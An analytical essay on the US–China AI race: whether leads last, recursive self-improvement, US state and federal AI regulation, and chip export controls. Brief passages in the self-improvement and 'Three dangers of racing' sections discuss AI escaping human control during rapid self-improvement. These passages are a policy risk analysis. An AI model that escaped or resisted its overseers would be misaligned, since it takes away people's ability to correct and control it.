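Four months passed between the releases of o1 and R1, but DeepSeek may have begun work on reasoning before o1 appeared. R1 would then be more a case of parallel discovery than of copying, though parallel discovery is no better for a company that hopes to keep its lead. OpenAI also kept improving its models during those months, so DeepSeek did not become its equal by matching o1 in January 2025. The example does show that OpenAI had one particular breakthrough to itself for only a short time.

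Some technologies spread to competitors much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson write that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. Both fields require huge investment, industrial capacity and know-how that nobody can learn from a paper. Arbel and Tokson treat AI as different, but the most advanced AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the United States may keep its lead in chips for years even if its lead in algorithms lasts only months.

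Supporters of the race mostly accept that AI knowledge leaks. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that someone could convey the key algorithmic secrets in a one-hour call, and expected China to steal them unless American companies greatly improved their security. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Its 2026 policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic says they have done this by using smuggled chips, renting American compute in foreign data centers and distilling American models. In July 2026 the company was still warning that distillation let Chinese developers close the gap rapidly, as Seth (2026)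 reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether a leader can keep its technology from leaking to rivals. Anthropic has an interest in an explanation that blames theft rather than its competitors' skill, but the explanation could still be right, in which case tighter controls would make American leads last longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that security can improve fast enough. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months. A country that feared it was about to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centers or, in an extreme case, bomb them.

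Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those cycles are still to come, but Anthropic's complaint about Chinese rivals in July 2026 is some evidence against the forecast.

### First movers in AI markets

Economic leads may be even less durable. Social networks are hard to leave because each user makes them more valuable to the others. Arbel and Tokson find few such network effects in AI and note that leading models change places on public rankings from month to month. A senior Google engineer wrote in an internal memo that the company had "no moat" and that OpenAI had none either. Users care about price, speed and reliability as well as ability, which leaves room for Chinese developers with cheaper models.

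Arbel and Tokson admit strong arguments on both sides, and that companies may find ways to keep customers. Their evidence also concerns models more than chips and data centers. A business can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a country that has built its data centers around one company's chips will find switching much harder. Their argument therefore applies less to the market version of the race, in which Washington wants the world to run on American hardware, than to a race to have the best model.

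### AI that speeds up AI research

The best counterargument is that past leads shrank while people did nearly all the research, but future leads might grow once AI does most of it. Amodei calls this the risk of a "runaway advantage" and wants to ensure that no authoritarian country reaches that stage first.

A six-month lead could become far more valuable if AI progress speeds up equally for the leader and the follower. Suppose that the ability of the best models doubles every year on some measure. The leader's model is then about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If ability doubles every three months instead, the same six months make the leader's model four times as good, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as good. To get further ahead in time as well, the leader must speed up in a way that the follower can't match.

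Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting advantage requires exponential growth, but that diminishing returns are normal in technology. According to the scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used to train it, each further improvement takes a larger increase in compute. Automated researchers would also run short of chips and electricity, and China is good at building power plants. Arbel and Tokson overstate this when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. Situational Awareness makes roughly that comparison for a decade of Chinese construction, which is much closer to the truth. If growth slows because of diminishing returns and these shortages, rivals catch up.

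Their reply is weaker if growth stays exponential for a few years. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves, but in the calculation above, a follower that starts six months late stays six months behind. That lead is enough for Aschenbrenner's argument, provided that the leader can turn it into military power before growth slows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that leads will last, but they concede that better algorithms may not run into the same diminishing returns as extra compute and data, and they regard the question as open.

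At least one leading developer thought the speed-up had begun. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He calls this recursive self-improvement and says it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. In November he proposed legal speed limits that would keep it from becoming complete, which suggests that people still do part of the work.

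If Amodei is right, a month's lead now represents more progress than it used to, which is the first step of the argument for a lasting lead. But the lead isn't necessarily getting longer, because followers may gain as much as the leader when the whole industry speeds up. A few fast months also don't show that progress will keep accelerating. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned and was arguing for a slowdown, so outside measurements would be stronger evidence than his description.

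A leader that pulled away would still need to control the AI it had built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid self-improvement makes control less likely, because people have less time to notice and correct problems. If the AI escapes control, no human has a decisive strategic advantage.

### Three dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, develops this point. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so it is not independent confirmation of that paper. It also consists more of arguments than of new data.

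The first danger is that a country may lose the race it helped start. At most one side can win, and the winner may not be the United States. This possibility counts against policies that raise the stakes on the assumption that the United States will win. It does not by itself refute the case for racing, since fear of being overtaken is also the main reason to race.

The second danger is war. As armed forces automate more of their work, leaders have less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may both enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government that saw a rival's AI improving explosively might attack before it was too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is cautious about this last scenario because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because it is hard to imagine either country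 attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over anyway.

The third danger, loss of control over AI, has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Building AGI is faster and easier without much concern for safety, so the least careful developer may finish first. A race also takes people and computing power away from safety research, and makes governments more secretive and less willing to cooperate.

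The paper uses these dangers to argue against Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend part of a lead on safety. The plan assumes that China would let the United States get far ahead without attacking, and then submit. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. Aschenbrenner could answer that a close race is still more dangerous than a lopsided one. That may well be true, but it supports his plan only if the United States can get a long lead without making China race harder.

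### Which premises hold up

The first premise has gained support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and the speed-up that Amodei describes would make early dates more plausible than they were when Aschenbrenner wrote. The date is still uncertain, but a government would be unwise to plan as if AGI were impossible in the near future.

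The third premise also has good reasons behind it, if AGI would bring decisive power. Amodei mainly fears that a state with automated surveillance and armed drones would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. That danger is greatest in a country that already represses its people. But an American monopoly on such power could also produce a dictator in the United States, so the premise supports strict limits on any winner as well as a preference for a democratic one.

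The fourth premise is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier models, researchers moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. This evidence describes behavior at one time and would not reveal a secret program. Aschenbrenner didn't claim to have seen China racing either. He wrote about what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort. Whether this precaution is sensible depends on China's aims and on whether American preparations would provoke such an effort.

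The race depends most on the second premise, which is also the hardest to judge. Leads in AI models have been short so far, and nobody has turned one into lasting dominance. But almost all of that record comes from years when AI did little of the research, so it is weak evidence about what happens when AI does most of it. Measuring how fast American and Chinese developers each improve their models over several generations would provide better evidence. The case for a runaway lead would be much weaker if the followers sped up about as much as the leader, while Aschenbrenner's argument would look much stronger if they were more months behind with each generation.

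## How the race argument is used against domestic AI rules in the United States

In June 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, told technology leaders that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI and warned them about overregulation, CIO Dive reported. A year later, after leaving that job, he thought the United States was six to nine months ahead but still warned that too much regulation could lose that lead, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

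Warnings like these rest on an argument with four steps:

1. A rule costs AI developers time or money.
2. That cost delays their best models.
3. The delay lets Chinese developers gain ground.
4. The lost ground harms American security more than the rule protects it.

The first step requires an estimate of how much work and time compliance takes. Publishing a safety plan may occupy a few employees for some weeks, while a licensing system could delay a product for a year. The second step holds only if the burden falls on something that limits progress. A company that spends billions on chips can hire more lawyers without buying fewer chips, but it can't sell a model while it waits for a permit. The third step depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime, including how much their own government slows them down.

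The fourth step is the hardest to support, because it requires putting a value on each month of lead over China and estimating the harm the rule would prevent. Some of that harm also affects national security, for example if a model helps criminals attack a power grid. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a rule would be worth having if the harm it prevented exceeded the cost of compliance plus the value of any lost lead.

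People who invoke the race often treat a lead over China as too valuable to weigh against other goods. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that, in military AI, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They object that regulators already weigh technological leadership against other goods when regulating drugs, cars and power plants, and they see no reason to exempt AI.

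### A 30-day review and an eight-month lead

Since June 2026, the US government has had a voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models up to 30 days before release. Suppose the review were compulsory and always took the full 30 days.

The best official estimate of the US lead comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The center used a method from educational testing that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, as it would for students and exam questions. The estimate covers only publicly released models.

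Taking one month from eight leaves seven. The review could cost the United States the rest of its lead only on further assumptions:

- **The review adds to the delay.** Developers already test models before release, and a review that runs alongside those tests may add little.
- **It holds up the next model too.** A developer that can keep training, and use the finished model internally, loses a month of sales but little research time.
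- **The delays accumulate.** If every American model comes out a month late, the lead stays at seven months. It keeps shrinking only if work on each model has to wait for the review of the previous one.
- **Chinese developers lose no time.** Those who distill American models need access to them first, so a later release may delay them as well.
- **Security depends on the release date.** If government agencies can use a model during its review, the armed forces need not get it any later.

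Even if all five assumptions held, the lead would take years to disappear. Suppose a new American model takes six months to develop, the review adds a month, and Chinese developers still take six. The lead then shrinks by a month with each generation, so an eight-month lead is gone after eight generations, or 56 months.

A British government institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By the same calculation, a four-month lead would disappear in 28 months. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about two months behind, and a lead that short would disappear in 14 months. But DeepSeek chose the tests behind those figures, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

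A single 30-day review is a poor example of a rule that could make the United States lose the race, and a much better example would be a review that took most of a year and stopped all further work.

### The case for light rules

Sacks and his allies can accept this arithmetic because they worry less about one short review than about a system in which developers need permission and the list of conditions grows. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that the Chinese model outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public ranking at roughly 40 percent lower cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still well below the newest frontier models on tests of hacking ability.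 But Sacks' argument requires only that American companies have serious competition and little time to waste.

Early rules also rely on guesses about a technology that changes within months, and legislatures are slow to repeal rules that turn out badly. Ted Cruz's warning against "European-style regulations" draws on the fact that Europe regulates technology more heavily than the United States and has produced fewer large technology companies.

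The companies' strongest complaint is about conflicting state laws. In mid-2025 the states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the most demanding state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though voters in other states didn't elect its legislators. Large companies can afford to track 50 sets of rules, but the same fixed cost may be a serious burden for a start-up. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both asked the White House for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

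This is a good argument for uniform rules, and it doesn't depend on competition with China. It is a weaker argument for few rules, since a single federal law could also be strict.

### The reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

The law professor Gilad Abiri wrote the most direct reply to the deregulatory argument, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing for security, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first with few safeguards makes a country safer on balance.

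Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to challenge the first assumption. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public ranking by users fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment.

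These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up. When two models both answer most of the questions correctly, a test can no longer measure the difference between them, and CAISI still found an eight-month gap in 2026. Sacks also thinks the lead is short, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Every month matters if a short lead can become decisive, which is still unsettled. If rivals always catch up, a month gained by dropping a rule is soon lost, while the risks may remain.

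Abiri's evidence against the second assumption is more mixed. Some of it answers Cruz well. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Other examples come from further afield:

- British financial companies that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where they could test products under supervision, raised about 15 percent more money. But a sandbox makes existing rules easier to live with, so its success says little about the effect of adding new ones.
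- IBM reported that data standards cut the time it needed to clear data for use by more than half. The standards were part of the company's own governance program.
- A survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth was about digital assets, although Abiri presents it as early evidence on AI.
- The median review of a new drug by the Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That is a large improvement, but 9.9 months is still longer than the whole American lead in CAISI's estimate.

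The drug example supports Abiri's point that a rule's design matters greatly, and it also shows why Sacks would fear a similar agency for AI. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. By one estimate, the law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

China's own rules bear on the first two assumptions. China began requiring security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for approval. Chinese developers are therefore more constrained than Sacks implied in January 2025, when he wrote that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." Baidu's wait also shows that reviews can cause long delays, although Abiri adds that most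 leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard.

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country without safeguards becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody controls. If AI spreads as fast as Abiri thinks, adversaries will soon have the same dangerous tools. This is the best part of the reply, because it makes security a reason for regulation as well as against it. But it doesn't show that a particular rule would prevent any of these harms, and an American law can't control a model that someone downloads from China.

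Abiri also describes an extreme form of the opposing view, in which an extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from early oversight. Few of the people quoted go that far. Altman, for instance, asked senators for "sensible regulation". Abiri's reply rebuts the claim that any safety rule would slow the United States too much, but Abiri would need evidence about a particular rule to rebut the more modest claim that it would do so.

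### From SB 1047 to the moratorium

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Opponents warned that the bill would help China. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks because they concerned national security.

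Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but his veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also praised California's AI companies, so he may well have worried about driving them away, but that worry need not have been about China, since companies could also leave for other states such as Texas.

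Ideology explains the repeal of Biden's AI order at least as well as competition with China does. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, which takes some effort but does not stop a release. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage did not mention China. After Trump revoked the order, the White House called its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership.

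The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", combined the same motives. It directed agencies to remove regulations that held back AI. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, which does little to help an American company train a model sooner than a Chinese one. The plan kept some oversight by calling for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

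While officials were preparing the plan, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House included one in Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. The Senate's version pressured states by making $500 million in new broadband funding depend on the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Sacks, Michael Kratsios, Microsoft and Meta among the supporters. The head of a technology trade group called the measure "important in the race against China", and advertisements made the same case.

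On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported that opponents outside Congress included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws covering privacy and children's safety online. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the night of voting.

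Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and a vote on the compromise would probably have been much closer. The senators also didn't reject the race with China. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, attacked the compromise as a giveaway to technology companies but also wanted a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers", as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported.

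### Federal preemption since December 2025

Later in 2025 Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, but Republican leaders left the measure out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. The order says the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. It also objects, on grounds unrelated to speed, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

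Trump's executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and tied some broadband money to a state's AI rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump needed the courts or Congress to go further.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. It would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but would stop them from regulating AI development. The framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes this as the administration's theory of where state authority should end. China is one reason for the theory, but the interstate argument does not depend on it.

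Three proposals followed, and each offered federal rules along with limits on the states:

- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- **July 2026:** Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.
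- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Critics objected to the June draft for different reasons. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The legal research group LawAI called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

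Obernolte used American leadership to argue for regulation. He promised that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

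### The state laws that passed anyway

Meanwhile, three large states adopted rules for frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties. The table compares these rules with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan and means of shutdown; no release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm; yearly outside audits |
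| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

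Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, three months after the moratorium failed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state laws. She had negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026.

By then the largest developers had become more supportive of state laws. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state rules in 2025, backed Illinois's bill in May 2026, as did Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the approach "reverse federalism" and said that if enough big states passed matching laws, "you would de facto create a national standard". Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* adds that companies could accept such a standard and knew a federal one would be hard to get.

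OpenAI changed its position and accepted state rules once they began to match one another, which suggests that its complaint about conflicting laws was at least partly sincere. It may also have concluded that some regulation was coming and that this was the least burdensome kind. Either way, it evidently didn't think that a safety framework and a yearly audit would make the United States lose the race to China.

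### Why some rules failed and others passed

Opponents of regulation invoked China in most of these disputes, so that argument alone can't explain why the results differed. California comes closest to a controlled comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier safety bills, and the same governor vetoed the first and signed the second exactly a year later. DeepSeek released R1 between the two decisions, which should have made the China argument more persuasive.

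The main difference between SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed is that SB 53 burdens companies less. Experts Newsom convened after the veto recommended transparency, and SB 53 followed their advice. It requires companies to disclose what they do about safety but doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model, so it is hard to argue that the burden would delay AI development. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Trump had since revoked Biden's order on AI, which gave Newsom less reason to wait for federal action.

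Federalism better explains the moratorium's defeat. The 17 Republican governors who opposed it were defending their states' power to make laws, and the moratorium offered no federal protections in return. Blackburn's objections also concerned children and privacy, and state laws on those subjects would hardly affect the race to build frontier models. The moratorium was so broad that it threatened many laws with no plausible connection to China.

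Ideology is most convincing as an explanation for the actions Trump could take alone. He could revoke an order and rewrite federal guidance without persuading a governor or a Democrat, and some of what he removed had little bearing on the speed of AI development. In Congress, where he needed other people's votes, the argument about competing with China did not win enough of them.

The race argument may still have influenced the rules that passed. Legislators who expect to hear that a bill helps China have a reason to drop licenses and waiting periods before they publish a draft, and none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for government permission. But fear of losing companies to other states would have the same effect, and so would companies' ordinary lobbying against expensive rules.

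## How the same argument brings export controls and state supervision

Some American politicians cited China as a reason not to make AI developers ask for permission, but the federal government also cited it to justify requiring permission for chip sales. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers. By the end of 2026, the Commerce Department was also restricting which customers a data center in Malaysia could serve, and it had once made an American developer withdraw two of its models.

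Someone who accepts the race narrative will oppose measures that slow American developers and support measures that slow Chinese ones more, so the narrative isn't in itself an argument for light government. Chip controls are awkward for this view because they may hold back Chinese developers but also cost American chipmakers sales.

### How chip controls limit training

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit for data center chips is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

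A shortage of chips slows training more than it prevents it. Suppose a training run keeps 10,000 chips busy for 100 days. A developer with 2,000 of the same chips would need 500 days, and by then its rivals would have trained newer models. It could look for a method that takes less computing, but its rivals can use efficient methods too, and they have five times as many chips. It would also have fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers.

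Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making substitutes for the chips it can't buy. In October 2023 BIS added more types of equipment and extended the license requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The US also needs its allies' cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

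### Where the controls leak

At first, Chinese developers could buy chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with one another above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. BIS dropped the speed test in October 2023, which brought the H800 under the controls.

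Chips also reach China through smugglers. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in efforts to smuggle chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

A Chinese company might also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. Sellers have needed a license for such sales since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a later, broader rule. Quartz (2026) reported that this may have let Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a license. A year after the announcement, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied.

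Finally, a Chinese company can rent chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, and until November 2026 it was unclear how far the export rules covered this.

### Denying China chips or spreading American ones

The Biden administration and Anthropic wanted to win the AI race by denying China compute, while Sacks and Nvidia want to win it by spreading American chips and models worldwide, as Transformer describes.

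The choice between restricting and selling chips depends largely on how soon the contest will be decided. If AGI arrives within a few years and settles it, Washington need not worry much that its controls encourage a Chinese chip industry that will take ten years to mature. If the competition lasts for decades, that industry may matter more than a lead of several months. Krishnan, the White House adviser, dismisses talk of imminent AGI, which is consistent with his allies' support for chip sales.

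Denying China American chips has a drawback, since Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia become customers of Huawei. The other strategy, called diffusion, assumes that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 are evidence against that assumption. If China intends to build its own chips anyway, American sales increase its compute now without making it much more dependent in the future. The case for diffusion is stronger in countries that have no chipmakers of their own to protect.

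The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, Biden's last major chip rule, tried to combine the two. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and its stated purpose, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, it also controlled the weights of closed models, which are the trained parameters that their developers keep private. Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and Trump's officials abandoned the rule before most companies had to comply.

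### From the first controls to the remote-access rule

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips and equipment covered, along with Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Further limits on China's ability to make advanced chips | Tighter |
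| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | License requirement for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Tighter |

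National security alone can't explain the August 2025 deal, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to a Chinese developer. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses for chips like the H200. The rule introduced that month attached conditions that are easier to defend than the payment. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these include certification from sellers that American buyers have enough supply, independent testing in the United States, and checks on who will use the chips, including remotely.

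Renting out computing power doesn't involve shipping anything, so the November rule regulates the chips instead. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, and an H800 has about the same TPP as an H100. Networked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work between buildings. Operators who already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

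The same rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with diffusion, because Sacks wants countries like these to use American technology. A Malaysian company now has to wait for Washington's permission, while a Chinese supplier would presumably be willing to sell it chips immediately.

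BIS (2026) didn't name China in its press release. It said the rule would stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. But the choice of customers leaves little doubt that China is the target, because no other country on the list has AI developers near the frontier.

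Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Morrison Foerster notes that observers predicted intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip smuggling. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* also suggests the rule could help the department counter criticism.

### What Congress has decided

As of December 9, 2026, Congress had not passed any of the chip measures in its annual defense bill. A senior House Republican had released the text the day before, and the House could vote that week, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported. The text includes three bills:

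- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The package would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make businesses track their chips, and have the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. The H200 is older and weaker than Blackwell chips, so the 18-month ban alone would not undo the January decision. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said the MATCH Act was softer than its original version but would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

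The race narrative made chip controls respectable, but it seems to have taken a scandal to overcome opposition from Nvidia, which stood to lose from them. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. By July 2026 a move was under way to add all three current measures to the bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Lawmakers could invoke a race with China throughout this period, but Nvidia's standing in Congress changed late in 2026. Senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China and about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The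 Business Times credits the criticism of Huang and Nvidia with persuading lawmakers to back the package.

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

When the first controls came into force in 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to months by early 2025 and seemed to be down to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Earlier in 2026, official American testers had found that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind, a larger gap but still much less than three years.

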